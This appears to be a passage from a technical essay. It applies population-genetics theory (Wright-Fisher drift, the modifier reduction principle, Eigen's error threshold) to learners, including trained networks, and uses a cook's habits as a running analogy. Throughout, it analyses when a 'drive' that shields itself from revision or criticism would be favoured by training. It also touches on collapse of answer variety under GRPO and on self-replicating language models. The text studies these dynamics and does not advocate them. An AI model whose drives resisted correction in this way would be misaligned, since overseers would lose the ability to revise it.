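A cook doesn't have 100 copies of a habit, so we need another meaning for *N*. In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009), *N* is the number of observations a learner makes between updates. Two players choose moves by softmax and revise their estimates once every *N* rounds of a game. With infinite *N*, their choices follow a form of the replicator equation that includes the temperature term. With finite *N*, their choices scatter around that path by an amount proportional to 1/√*N*.

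The scatter can also change the outcome. In rock-paper-scissors with slight forgetting, players with unlimited observations end up playing each move a third of the time, but players who update after ten rounds keep cycling. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) extends the analysis to more players and likewise treats batch size as the counterpart of population size.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the sample a model trains on as the population. If the new model's probabilities equal the frequencies in that sample, the process is identical to the Wright-Fisher model, a standard description of genetic drift. Trained sequence-generating networks deviate from it because they assign some probability to items absent from the sample, so they lose variety more slowly than drift alone predicts.

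Most learners also change only part of their policy after each batch. If a learner moves its shares a fraction *a* of the way towards the frequencies in *n* trials, this multiplies the effect of selection by *a* but the variance due to chance by *a*². Relative to selection, drift is then as strong as in a population of *n*/*a*. A cook who learns from eight dishes an evening and adjusts a tenth of the way has an effective population of about 80. Smaller adjustments therefore favour the better drive, but learning takes longer.

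The analogy is weakest at extinction. A type with no copies left is gone, but a softmax policy keeps some probability on every option, and Galla notes that the learning system has no extinction. However, an option the learner never samples can't earn reinforcement, so it may be lost in practice.

### Takeover among equally correct answers

Reinforcement learning on language models can produce a takeover in which the winner has no advantage in reward and no protection from revision. When a program checks whether an answer is correct, every correct answer earns the same reward, yet training often concentrates the model's probability on very few of them.

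Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reproduced this in a learner simple enough to observe completely. It uses softmax to choose among 20 tokens, three of them correct. At each of 300 steps, the learner samples a group of tokens, earns a reward of 1 for each correct token and 0 for each incorrect one, and updates with GRPO. The researchers ran it five times from each of three starting points.

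When the correct tokens started out equally likely, one of them came to dominate in every run. The winner was arbitrary, with one token winning three runs and the other two winning one each. The token that started out most likely won all five runs when the starting odds were 4 to 2 to 1, and also when they were only 1.5 to 1.2 to 1. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so the collapse would not have shown up in the learner's accuracy.

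Sampling drift starts this process but can't fully explain it. With drift alone, each token's chance of winning would equal its starting fraction. The favourite, which started with 41 percent at odds of 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, would then win all five runs only about once in 86 tries.

The rest comes from the learning rule. GRPO gives every correct sample the same positive adjustment, so a token that turns up twice as often in the group has its score raised twice as much. For two correct tokens with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, Lochab and colleagues calculate

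expected change in ln(*x*₁/*x*₂) = η*A*⁺*K*(*x*₁ − *x*₂),

where η is the learning rate, *K* the group size and *A*⁺ the adjustment for a correct sample. Any lead increases itself. This is the same bias towards common actions as in ordinary policy gradient, whereas under the replicator equation two equally rewarded actions would keep a constant ratio. A token whose probability falls far below 1/*K* then hardly ever appears. In groups of eight, a token with a probability of 0.001 turns up in fewer than 1 percent of them.

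Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of some colour adds more balls of that colour. The comparison explains why early luck persists, but it understates the collapse, because a classical urn usually settles on a random mixture of colours. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a form of natural selection and analyses an idealised model without sampling noise. In that model, as long as the checker is better than chance, the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability.

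A lead grows only while the learner still makes mistakes, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* makes a similar argument about sampled updates, but uses it to explain why variety may shrink in practice, not to prove that variety must always collapse under exact average updates.

In actual language models the narrowing is common, though less complete. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of problem for which a program can identify which solution a model used. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this probability fell after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. The number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell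 from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 map-colouring-style problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Because the researchers did not train this model, the result doesn't show what caused its answers to concentrate on so few colourings.

Other learning rules preserve more variety with the same kind of reward. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and moves towards the changes that earn more reward. They measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts at a problem was correct. After training on easy problems, GRPO did worse than the untrained model on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, while the alternative improved both averages. These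 measures tend to fall when a model repeats itself, but they track the variety of solutions only indirectly.

In Lochab's experiment, one token took over even though all the tokens started equal and none could influence its own revision. A drive's dominance is therefore not evidence that it protects itself.

Even a dominant drive that resists change may not be self-protecting. D'Aliberti and colleagues show that a solution that has become rare hardly appears in the model's samples and so receives almost no reinforcement, which makes the loss of variety hard to reverse. To counter this, they stored one example of each correct solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally, which increased both variety and accuracy. The same procedure could help detect self-protection. A drive that dominates only because its rivals are never sampled should weaken once training supplies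 those rivals from outside, while one that blocks its own revision should stay dominant for longer.

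## Why drives that lower their own rate of revision are favoured

In the example with drives A and P, revision could only do harm, because whatever it removed went into the pool and stayed there. Real criticism sometimes improves a habit, and a cook who ignores every complaint misses the useful ones. Mutation involves a similar trade-off, since a few mutations are improvements. Population geneticists have found that selection still favours lower mutation rates if the population has reached equilibrium and a few other conditions hold. A learner meets some of these conditions only part of the time.

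### Modifier genes

A *modifier gene* changes how faithfully other genes pass from parent to offspring, but has no effect of its own on survival or fertility. A gene for a DNA repair enzyme would qualify if repairing other genes were all it did. Selection can't favour such a gene directly, so it spreads only if it tends to occur together with good versions of the genes it modifies. Altenberg (2009) calls this induced selection in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*.

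The counterpart in the cook is a general stubbornness. It makes the cook's other habits, good and bad, harder to change, though it doesn't itself improve the food or earn praise.

The *reduction principle* describes which modifiers spread when selection and mutation are nearly in balance. A new modifier that multiplies the rate of every change from one type to another by the same factor invades if and only if that factor is below 1. The principle also covers migration and recombination, the reshuffling of genes when parental chromosomes exchange pieces. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, the lowest possible rates, typically zero, are the only ones that no rival can displace in a large population in a constant environment.

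### Karlin's theorem

The principle rests on a theorem that the mathematician Samuel Karlin published in 1982. Suppose a habit comes in several versions with different growth factors. In each round every version grows, and then a fraction *m* of it changes. A matrix **P** gives the probabilities of what each version turns into (the bold letter has nothing to do with drive P). If **I** is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the mixing step is

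**M**(*m*) = (1 − *m*)**I** + *m***P**.

If **D** is the diagonal matrix of growth factors, a full round multiplies the versions' influences by **M**(*m*)**D**. After many rounds, total influence grows each round by a constant factor ρ(*m*), the largest eigenvalue of this product. Karlin proved that ρ(*m*) falls as the amount of mixing, *m*, rises, provided that the growth factors are not all equal and every version can eventually turn into every other.

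Suppose the cook can taste a sauce just before serving, with a growth factor of 1.10, or too early, with a growth factor of 1.00. **P** swaps the two, so each evening a fraction *m* of each version turns into the other. The long-run growth factor is then the larger solution of

ρ² − 2.1(1 − *m*)ρ + 1.1(1 − 2*m*) = 0.

| Fraction that switches, *m* | Long-run growth factor | Share of the better version at the start of a round |
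|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.090 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.059 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.050 | 50% |

At *m* = 0.1, the better version starts each round with 59.1 of every 100 units of influence and grows to 65.0, while the other stays at 40.9. A tenth of each then switches, so 6.5 units leave the better version and only 4.1 enter it. Each unit is equally likely to switch in either direction, but most of the influence is in the better version, so switching causes a net loss of influence from the version that grows faster.

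The theorem holds even if most revisions are improvements. If nine revisions in ten end in the better version, whichever version they start from, ρ falls from 1.100 at *m* = 0 to 1.094 at *m* = 0.1 and 1.090 at *m* = 1. Once the better version dominates, there is little left to improve, but one revision in ten still produces the worse version.

Suppose the tasting habit has settled at *m* = 0.1, and stubbornness then lowers *m* to 0.01 in a small part of it. In the first round, the stubborn part grows by a factor of 1.059, the same as the rest. But it loses less of the better version, whose share of the stubborn part rises from 59 to 61 percent after one round and eventually to 90 percent. By then the stubborn part grows by a factor of 1.090 per round, gaining about 2.9 percent on the rest each time. Stubbornness is not itself praised, but it spreads because the stubborn part keeps more of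 the better version, which was already growing.

### From Feldman to a general proof

The first results concerned recombination. In 1967 Masatoshi Nei modelled a gene that controls recombination between two others, and in 1972 Marcus Feldman published a full stability analysis of the model. Near equilibrium, a new version of the controlling gene could spread only if it reduced recombination. Feldman, Karlin and others soon found the same pattern for genes that control mutation and migration.

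A modifier can spread even if it lowers the population's average fitness. Altenberg (2011), in *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments*, recounts how a rival explanation, that a modifier spreads if it raises average fitness, failed. Karlin and a colleague found a case in which less recombination would lower average fitness, and in 1980 Feldman and colleagues showed that a gene reducing recombination would still spread in that case. A drive that resists revision could likewise spread while making the cook worse at cooking.

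Karlin proved the 1982 theorem to learn how dividing a population affects its genetic variety. Altenberg connected it to modifier genes in his 1984 thesis, *A Generalization of Theory on the Evolution of Modifier Genes*. The thesis also covers cultural transmission, where the counterpart of a low mutation rate is traditionalism, a culturally inherited tendency to pass on culture unchanged.

When a modifier only partly reduces the rate of change, the early general proof applies only if offspring always inherit the modifier together with the genes it modifies. Altenberg and Feldman (1987), in *Selection, generalized transmission and the evolution of modifier genes*, conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary. Altenberg (2008), in *The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission*, proved the conjecture for any number of genes, any number of versions of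 each and any constant pattern of selection. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017) brought mutation, migration and recombination into a single mathematical framework.

### Learners that are still improving

The principle applies near equilibrium, which a learner still finding better habits has not reached. Palmer and Feldman (2012), in *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, simulated seven lineages with mutation rates from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. Every lineage started with the worse of two versions of a gene, and the better version had a 10 percent advantage.

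In an unlimited population and a constant environment, the fastest mutator was ahead at generation 100 because it reached the better version first. By generation 1,000 the next fastest had overtaken it because it lost the better version less often, and progressively slower mutators then took the lead. In a population of 10,000, chance changed the outcome. The early success of the fast mutators drove the slowest lineages extinct before their low mutation rates could help them, and lineages with a mutation rate of one in a thousand won.

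Palmer and Feldman then let the environment switch at random, so that each version of the gene was better for an average of *T* generations at a time. With a large enough population, the lineage with a mutation rate of about 1/*T* outcompeted the others. Lineages with higher rates lost too many good copies late in each period, and those with lower rates adapted too slowly after each switch.

Bacteria also evolve higher mutation rates in the laboratory. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* cites experiments in which *E. coli* short of glucose did so within about 2,400 generations. One explanation is hitchhiking, in which a strain that mutates often is more likely to produce a beneficial mutation, and the gene for frequent mutation spreads with it. Another is that stress shrinks the effective population, which weakens selection for low rates.

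A cook in a new kitchen, like a population with the wrong version of a gene, starts out poorly adapted, so habits that change easily are at first more likely to hit on what the kitchen rewards. Habits that resist change should become more common mainly after the cook's performance has levelled off, and less common again when the kitchen's demands change. The same should apply to a network's drives during training, if they follow these equations at all.

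### Whether protection shares the fate of the drive

A modifier benefits from low mutation only if it stays with the genes it protects. Recombination can separate them, but Altenberg's proof shows that this only weakens the association. A modifier that stops all change invades even if offspring inherit it independently of the genes it protects.

Hitchhiking towards higher mutation rates requires a closer association between the modifier and the genes it affects. In the simulations in *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species*, high rates evolved mainly when the modifier always stayed with those genes, the environment changed quickly and at least a quarter of mutations were beneficial. Without that link, high rates required fast environmental change and 50 percent of mutations to be beneficial.

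Drive P meets this condition because dismissing complaints is part of the drive. A general stubbornness meets it only if the learning process gives it some of the credit for the habits it protects. In a person, praise might give it that credit by strengthening whatever tendencies were active at the time. Backpropagation would not, because it assigns credit to each weight separately. If stubbornness depended on separate weights with no effect on current performance, their gradient would be zero. Ordinary training could preserve such a tendency but would not strengthen it by association.

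The tendency that protects a drive from revision must also resist being revised. Altenberg's *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* (2013) applies the theorem to a speculative theory in which universes reproduce through black holes and pass on slightly altered physical constants. The law of inheritance that copies the constants most faithfully comes to dominate, but the model assumes that each law passes to the offspring unchanged. A cook's stubbornness is not guaranteed to stay unchanged, since a patient head chef might wear it down.

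### Partial control

The theorem assumes that stubbornness lowers the rate of every kind of revision by the same proportion. Altenberg acknowledges that genes do not meet this requirement in nature, where several processes alter them at once. Habits probably don't meet it either. Someone who brushes off complaints about a habit, for example, won't change it in response to criticism but may still forget it.

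According to Altenberg's *principle of partial control*, if a modifier controls only some of the processes that change the selected genes, selection may favour an increase in the rates of those it controls. In the presence of mutation, researchers have found such increases for recombination but not for migration. One theory of why sex evolved depends on the increases in recombination.

The 2011 paper analyses organisms that can leave their home patch or stay, while the patches themselves switch between two environments. If the environments last τ₁ and τ₂ generations on average, leaving more often raises long-run growth when

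1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂ > 1.

If both last equally long, this means less than two generations each.

The same can happen in the tasting example. If the head chef swaps 80 percent of each version for the other every evening, a habit that never changes on its own has a long-run growth factor of 1.049. A habit that also reverses itself completely every evening has a higher factor, 1.054, because the two reversals often cancel out. When the chef swaps less than half, the habit grows fastest if it never reverses itself. In this example, partial control overturns the reduction principle only if outside changes are very fast. Altenberg describes the conditions for other combinations of processes as an open problem.

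In the 2009 model, a modifier can set a separate mutation rate for each of several genes, and some rates may rise if others fall far enough. Genes that make no difference to fitness are exempt from the principle. By analogy, a drive could become harder to revise in the parts that earn reward while its unimportant details remain easy to change.

Protecting only the better habit from revision gives faster growth than protecting both. If 1 percent of the better-tasting habit changes each evening but half of the poorer one does, the long-run growth factor is 1.098, compared with 1.090 when both change at 1 percent. Learning often targets failures, so a learner that can tell its good habits from its bad ones has less to gain from resisting all revision than the theorem suggests.

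### The price of protection

The analysis so far has assumed that stubbornness has no drawback, but drive P lost some reward by brushing off complaints. In the model of reproducing universes, a more faithful type can win even if it produces fewer offspring in every state. In the tasting example, a stubborn habit that cuts *m* from 0.1 to 0.01 can still invade if its stubbornness lowers both growth factors by up to 2.8 percent. Even with perfect protection from revision, the limit is 3.7 percent. If the reduction exceeds the limit, the more open habit wins.

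Further protection also brings smaller and smaller gains. Lowering *m* from 0.1 to 0.01 gains 2.9 percent a round, lowering it again to 0.001 gains 0.8 percent, and eliminating the rest gains only 0.1 percent. Biologists propose a *drift barrier* for this reason. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* explains that mutation rates should fall until genetic drift keeps selection from lowering them further. Sampling drift would have a similar effect in a learner, so we should expect revision rates to be low but not exactly zero.

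### When exploration rates evolve

Mintz and Fu (2022), in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, let the rate of exploration evolve. Each individual has a trait between 0 and 1, such as its probability of cooperating. Traits spread according to their payoffs, and exploration replaces a trait with a nearby value drawn from a normal distribution with variance *u*. They then test whether a rare group with a slightly different *u* would grow. Changing *u* affects how far traits move, so it doesn't scale every change equally. Altenberg lists this kind of variation as an open problem, so the simulations test the principle in a case its proof doesn't cover.

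In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, evolution could only reduce exploration. Yet populations that explored more had higher average payoffs, because their members defected less. In the Stag Hunt, where each player does best by matching the other, exploration also fell, unless it started so high that selection had no effect on it. In the Hawk-Dove game, where each does best by choosing the opposite of the other, exploration fell or was neutral, depending on how much fighting reduced payoffs. Mintz and Fu conjecture that no game with two players and two actions favours high exploration, but they cite work on rock-paper-scissors in which selection favoured an intermediate rate.

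In another test, a single fitness peak moved back and forth across the range of traits. When the peak moved slowly, an intermediate exploration rate was best, and this best rate fell towards zero as the peak slowed further. When the peak moved quickly, a rate near zero was best, although populations that started with a high enough rate evolved ever higher ones.

The result for fast change seems to conflict with Palmer and Feldman's simulations, where more frequent switches favoured higher mutation rates. The likely reason is that their gene had only two versions, each wrong half the time, while a trait between 0 and 1 can settle on a compromise. A cook whose two head chefs take turns and disagree about salt could learn to switch quickly between their preferences, or could always use an amount that both will tolerate. A drive that resists revision can therefore survive rapid change if a tolerable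 compromise exists.

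## The error threshold: revision too fast for any drive to last

Even a drive that resists revision loses something in every round, and above the error threshold learning can't make up for the loss. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated this threshold for self-copying molecules of the kind that may have preceded living cells. His calculation applies to drives only under assumptions that many learners may not meet.

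### Eigen's model

A molecule in Eigen's model is a sequence of *L* symbols. Each time it reproduces, every symbol has a chance *u* of changing, independently of the others, so the chance of an exact copy is

*Q* = (1 − *u*)ᴸ.

One sequence, the *master sequence*, reproduces σ times as fast as any other. Suppose that mutants never change back. With the mutants' growth factor set to 1, the master's is σ, and its retained growth is σ*Q*. It can persist only if

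σ*Q* > 1.

The calculation that gave P's steady share of 58 percent also gives the master's steady share:

*x* = (σ*Q* − 1)/(σ − 1).

Taking logarithms of the condition for persistence gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

*L* < ln σ / [−ln(1 − *u*)] ≈ ln σ / *u*.

If the master reproduces twice as fast as the rest and each symbol has a 1 percent chance of changing, the limit is about 69 symbols.

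| Length | Chance of an exact copy | Steady share of the master sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.8% | 64% |
| 40 | 66.9% | 34% |
| 60 | 54.7% | 9% |
| 68 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 69 | 49.98% | 0% |

The maximum sequence length depends much more on copying accuracy than on reproductive advantage. Cutting *u* tenfold allows sequences ten times as long, whereas σ would have to rise from 2 to 1,024 to have the same effect. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) estimates that molecules without proofreading miscopy between one symbol in a hundred and one in a thousand, which would limit them to hundreds or perhaps a thousand symbols.

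The threshold also becomes sharper and lower as sequences get longer. Waclaw (2011), in *Random matrices and localization in the quasispecies theory*, gives a master sequence a tenfold advantage and finds a threshold of about 0.28 changes per symbol for 7 symbols and 0.074 for 30. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* simulates finite virus populations and also finds that the threshold falls almost in inverse proportion to genome length.

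### The thresholds of drives A and P

For drives A and P we already have a revision rate for the whole drive, so *Q* is one minus that rate. A drive with growth factor *w* can persist in competition with the pool, whose growth factor is 1.00, only if its revision rate is below 1 − 1/*w*.

For the ordinary drive A, this threshold is 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.1 percent. A's actual rate is 10 percent, so A loses influence to the pool even without P. The self-protecting drive P has a lower threshold, 4.8 percent, because it earns less reward, but its actual rate of 2 percent is below that. If a new head chef made all revision two and a half times as frequent, P's rate would be 5 percent and A's 25 percent. Both would then be above their thresholds, and the unorganised pool would end up with all the influence.

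P's steady share falls gradually as the revision rate rises, from 58 percent at a rate of 2 percent to 37 percent at 3 percent and 16 percent at 4 percent. Bull and colleagues compare this kind of decline to mountains that slope down into a plain. Just past the threshold, P also disappears very slowly. At a revision rate of 5 percent, P's retained growth is 0.9975, so once the pool dominates, P's share takes about 277 evenings to halve. Someone who watched the cook for a month could easily mistake the habit for a stable one.

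The gain from selection and the loss from mutation cancel at every mutation-selection balance, not only at the error threshold. When P has its usual 58 percent share, selection adds 0.0006 to the cook's average growth factor in each round and revision removes 0.0006. As P's revision rate approaches 4.8 percent, both amounts shrink to zero along with P's share. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) derives the threshold from the Price equation as the point where the gain and loss exactly cancel, but this condition locates the threshold only if we also know that the drive's share has reached zero.

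### Drives with many parts

A drive may have parts that must all stay intact for it to work, and these can be counted in place of symbols. To taste a sauce properly, the cook has to remember to do it, take a clean spoon, wait for the sauce to cool, compare the taste with a remembered standard, work out what is missing and add it. If losing any one of these steps makes the habit useless, its length is six.

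If each part has a 1 percent chance of revision per round, a habit with a growth factor of 1.10 can last with at most nine parts, and one with a growth factor of 1.05 with at most four. Faster revision should eliminate elaborate drives first. We can compare the six-part tasting habit, whose growth factor is 1.10, with the one-part habit of adding salt at the end, whose growth factor is 1.04.

| Revision rate per part | Retained growth of tasting | Retained growth of salting | Outcome |
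|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.036 | 1.030 | Tasting displaces salting |
| 2% | 0.974 | 1.019 | Salting displaces tasting |

Only the parts that affect reproduction count towards the length limit. Tejero and colleagues recall that Eigen's group added a stretch of symbols that made no difference to reproduction, and those symbols did not count. Likewise, revising whether the cook's spoon is wooden or metal does no harm, because the material makes no difference.

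Self-protection, on the other hand, can make a drive longer. *Hypercycle* describes a related problem at the origin of life, Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires proteins, a molecule needs a long sequence to encode them, and it can't maintain a long sequence without accurate copying. Eigen and Peter Schuster's proposed solution was the hypercycle, a ring of molecules that help to copy one another. A defence against criticism also consists of parts that revision can damage. Suppose a habit has four parts, each revised at a rate of 1 percent a round, so that its total losses are about 4 percent a round. Adding two parts that halve the rate for all six lowers the total to about 3 percent. If the new parts reduce the rate only to 0.8 percent, the total rises to almost 5 percent, and the habit would be better off without them.

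### Life beyond the threshold

When the master sequence is gone, all the remaining sequences in Eigen's model reproduce equally fast. An infinite population would spread evenly over every possible sequence. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) explains that the population's make-up then carries no information about which type was fittest. A real population is far too small to spread this widely, since even 69 two-valued symbols allow about 6 × 10²⁰ sequences. Instead, it forms a cluster of related variants that shifts as its members mutate. A cook in this state might care about the garnish one week and the temperature of the plates the next, without either concern lasting.

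The cook's behaviour need not be random, however. A cook who never tastes the same way twice may still taste every sauce. Similarly, many genetic sequences can produce the same trait, so a population may lose every version of a gene and still keep what the gene does. Tejero and colleagues describe one threshold for losing the sequences and another for losing the trait. The wandering also has a direction if some variants withstand mutation better than others, because the population gathers around them.

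Crossing a threshold may also leave a simpler drive in control, as it did with salting. Bull and colleagues simulate a sequence of 40 positions whose fitness falls in steps as mutations accumulate. As the mutation rate rises, the population drops from the perfect sequence to a plateau with 5 to 14 mutations, and later to one with 15 to 31. It skips the plateau with 1 to 4 mutations because that plateau's small fitness advantage doesn't make up for its narrowness. Peliti's *Quasispecies evolution in general mean-field landscapes* analyses fitness that depends on two traits. At high mutation rates, selection maintains neither trait. As the rate falls, selection may maintain one, then switch to the other, and finally maintain both. So the learner is left with no lasting drive only when revision exceeds the threshold of every available drive, not just the best one.

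### Landscapes without a threshold

Biologists picture the fitness of all possible sequences as a landscape. Eigen's has a single peak on a flat plain, and the threshold depends heavily on this shape. Wilke cites a proof that a threshold exists only if no mutation is lethal. Dead mutants can't compete with the master sequence, so some of it always survives in an infinite population of constant size. Tejero and colleagues calculate a weaker result for the single peak. Positions where a change would be fatal stop counting towards the sequence's length, so lethal mutations raise the threshold without necessarily removing it.

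In a learner, the counterpart of a lethal mutation is a revision that leaves a drive with no influence. If all of the cook's revised habits disappeared, no pool would build up to displace P. Our example has a threshold because revised habits keep some influence as fussiness.

Relearning also removes the strict threshold. Bull and colleagues show that if mutants can change back at any rate above zero, the fittest type never quite disappears. The effect can be considerable even if changing back is rare, for example if 0.1 percent of the pool turns back into P in each round.

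| P's revision rate | Steady share without relapses | Steady share with relapses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 59% |
| 4% | 16% | 23% |
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% |

With relapses, P's share no longer reaches zero at 4.8 percent, or at any other rate.

The length limit depends on the assumption that a drive with one broken part is worthless. Waclaw also lists a *multiplicative* landscape, in which each mutation reduces fitness by the same proportion. If each part of the tasting habit added 2 percent to its growth factor regardless of the others, selection could maintain each part whose revision rate stayed below about 2 percent, however many parts the habit had. We expect a length limit only for drives whose parts depend on one another.

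*Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (Palpal-latoco and Vega, 2026) concludes that the error threshold has no universal definition and doesn't exist in general. The paper expects most real populations with high mutation rates to be in an intermediate state, spread around a dominant type that may or may not be the fittest. A learner could be in a similar state, with one recognisable habit and many half-formed versions of it.

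### Whether selection fails

Some biologists describe the error threshold as the point where mutation overwhelms selection and the population's genetic information melts away. Tejero and colleagues object that selection works normally on both sides of it. They express the mutants' advantage over the master sequence as

*s* = 1/(σ*Q*) − 1,

which is negative below the threshold, zero at the threshold and positive above it. The mutants win because further mutation costs them nothing, since a mutant's mutated offspring still belongs to the mutant group. On this view, an error catastrophe is a special case of survival of the flattest.

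They are right about how the master sequence loses. The pool displaces P, as P displaced A, because its retained growth is higher. But the result can still be bad for the learner. As P's revision rate rises from 2 to 4.8 percent, the cook's average growth factor falls from 1.029 to 1.000, where it stays however fast revision becomes. By then, praise has no lasting effect on the cook's habits, and selection can't raise the average if everything in the pool is equally good.

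An error catastrophe also differs from extinction. Bull and colleagues point out that the error threshold depends on how fast types grow relative to one another, while extinction depends on whether anything grows at all. If the pool's growth factor were 1.02 and P's revision rate 3 percent, P's influence would still grow by 1.9 percent a round, but its share would shrink towards zero because the pool would grow faster.

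Evidence from viruses often fails to separate error catastrophe from extinction by other causes. Lauring and Andino (2010), in *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*, argue that many RNA viruses live close to the error threshold. In one example, a drug that raised poliovirus's mutation rate fourfold cut the amount of virus by 95 percent. But they also report the objection that such experiments don't show the loss of a master sequence, and that the number of mutations in a population only loosely predicts its extinction. Lethal mutations could kill the viruses without any error catastrophe. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold experimentally, and these drug experiments don't clearly demonstrate one either.

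### Small populations

In a finite population, chance can eliminate the best type even at mutation rates where it would persist in an infinite population. Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Wilke says the threshold depends only weakly on population size, and cites experiments with self-copying computer programs in which populations as small as 250 behaved much like larger ones.

Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, tested smaller populations as well. They started half of each population on a high, narrow fitness peak and half on a lower, broader one, let it evolve for 10,000 generations, and repeated this 2,000 times for every combination of population size and mutation rate. They recorded the mutation rate at which 95 percent of runs had lost a given peak. Small populations lost the high peak at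 much lower mutation rates than large ones, and size mattered most at 100 individuals or fewer. The two results are largely compatible, because this critical mutation rate rises steeply with size in small populations and levels off in larger ones.

The cook's effective population in the earlier example was about 80. If the comparison holds, sampling drift could eliminate the cook's best habit at a revision rate well below Eigen's threshold. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) derives a more general formula for the threshold that includes both population size and the number of possible types. It reduces to Eigen's formula only when both are large.

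### Exploration among many dispositions

Many learners lose influence over their own behaviour through exploration as well as revision. Suppose a learner chooses among *K* dispositions by softmax at a temperature *T*, as Boltzmann Q-learning does, and one disposition earns Δ more reward than each of the others. Once learning has settled, the better disposition's share is

e^(Δ/*T*) / (e^(Δ/*T*) + *K* − 1).

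We derived the following illustration from this formula, and it is not a published result. The better disposition has exactly half the total when Δ/*T* = ln(*K* − 1), which is close to ln *K* when *K* is large. With Δ = 1, it has other shares at the following temperatures.

| Number of dispositions, *K* | Temperature for a 90% share | Temperature for a 50% share | Temperature for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
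| 10 | 0.228 | 0.455 | None, since the share stays above 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.212 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0624 | 0.0724 | 0.0861 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.00430 | 0.00434 | 0.00438 |

With a thousand dispositions, the temperature has to nearly double for the better one's share to fall from 90 to 10 percent. With a million, a rise of 38 percent is enough, and with 10¹⁰⁰, a rise of 2 percent. The fall is therefore very close to a threshold when a learner has an astronomical number of dispositions, but nothing like one when it has a handful. The transition is also gradual for short molecules. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* examines sequences of up to 16 symbols and has to choose a definition of the threshold, which it places where master sequences make up half the total.

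Eigen's length limit reappears if each disposition is a series of *L* two-way choices and only one of the 2ᴸ possible series earns the extra reward. The rewarded disposition then has a 50 percent share at a temperature of about Δ/(*L* ln 2), so doubling the length halves that temperature. If every correct choice earned its own reward, each choice would respond smoothly to temperature, whatever the length.

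Even the sharpest of these transitions is milder than the loss of P to the pool, because the better disposition never disappears, and it regains control if the temperature falls. We don't know how many dispositions a brain or a network chooses among, so we can't use the formula to determine which row of the table applies.

### Thresholds measured in simulated learners

Nobody has measured an error threshold for competing drives inside a trained system. The noise threshold that Czégel and colleagues found applied to copied candidate solutions, not to lasting drives.

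The closest results for ordinary learning come from simulated neurons. In *Hebbian* learning, a connection between two neurons changes in strength when both are active together. In a brain, some of the chemical signal for this change may leak to neighbouring connections. *Hebbian Crosstalk and Input Segregation* (2012) compares this leakage, called *crosstalk*, to mutation.

Cox and Adams (2008), in *Hebbian Crosstalk Prevents Nonlinear Unsupervised Learning*, trained a small network to separate mixtures of independent signals. With two signals, the network did only slightly worse when 1 percent of each update went to the wrong connection than when none did. Above about 2 percent, its connection strengths cycled instead of settling, sometimes passing briefly through the right solution. The threshold varied with how the signals were mixed.

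In a later experiment, a single neuron with three inputs had to pick out one signal using complex statistical patterns across several inputs. Cox and Adams (2010) found in *Hocus-Socus* that, above a critical level of crosstalk, the neuron's connections jumped to the values it would have learned from simple correlations between pairs of inputs. The neuron still learned, but it learned something less sophisticated, much as fast revision leaves the cook with salting instead of tasting. Cox and Adams describe this as a generalisation of Eigen's threshold and report that learning from simple correlations deteriorates only gradually. *Input Statistics and Hebbian Crosstalk Effects* (2012), however, reports that for some inputs even simple learning loses its accuracy abruptly.

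These experiments show that a learner can have a sharp limit on errors in its updates. But they don't involve a population of drives, and misdirecting an update is not the same as revising one drive into another.

Hintze (2026) studied actual reproduction in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. A small language model wrote a program of 1,791 bytes, which then trained the next model to write the same program. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies, which implies about one error per 5,400 bytes. All 17 altered programs failed to produce a working model, so the line could die out but no mutant could displace it. When Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments that the computer ignores, a harmless change in them passed to all 20 offspring. In other experiments the models copied and mutated their own weights, and most populations died out at the highest of four mutation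 rates. In all these cases whole models reproduced, so the results provide little evidence about drives within a single model.

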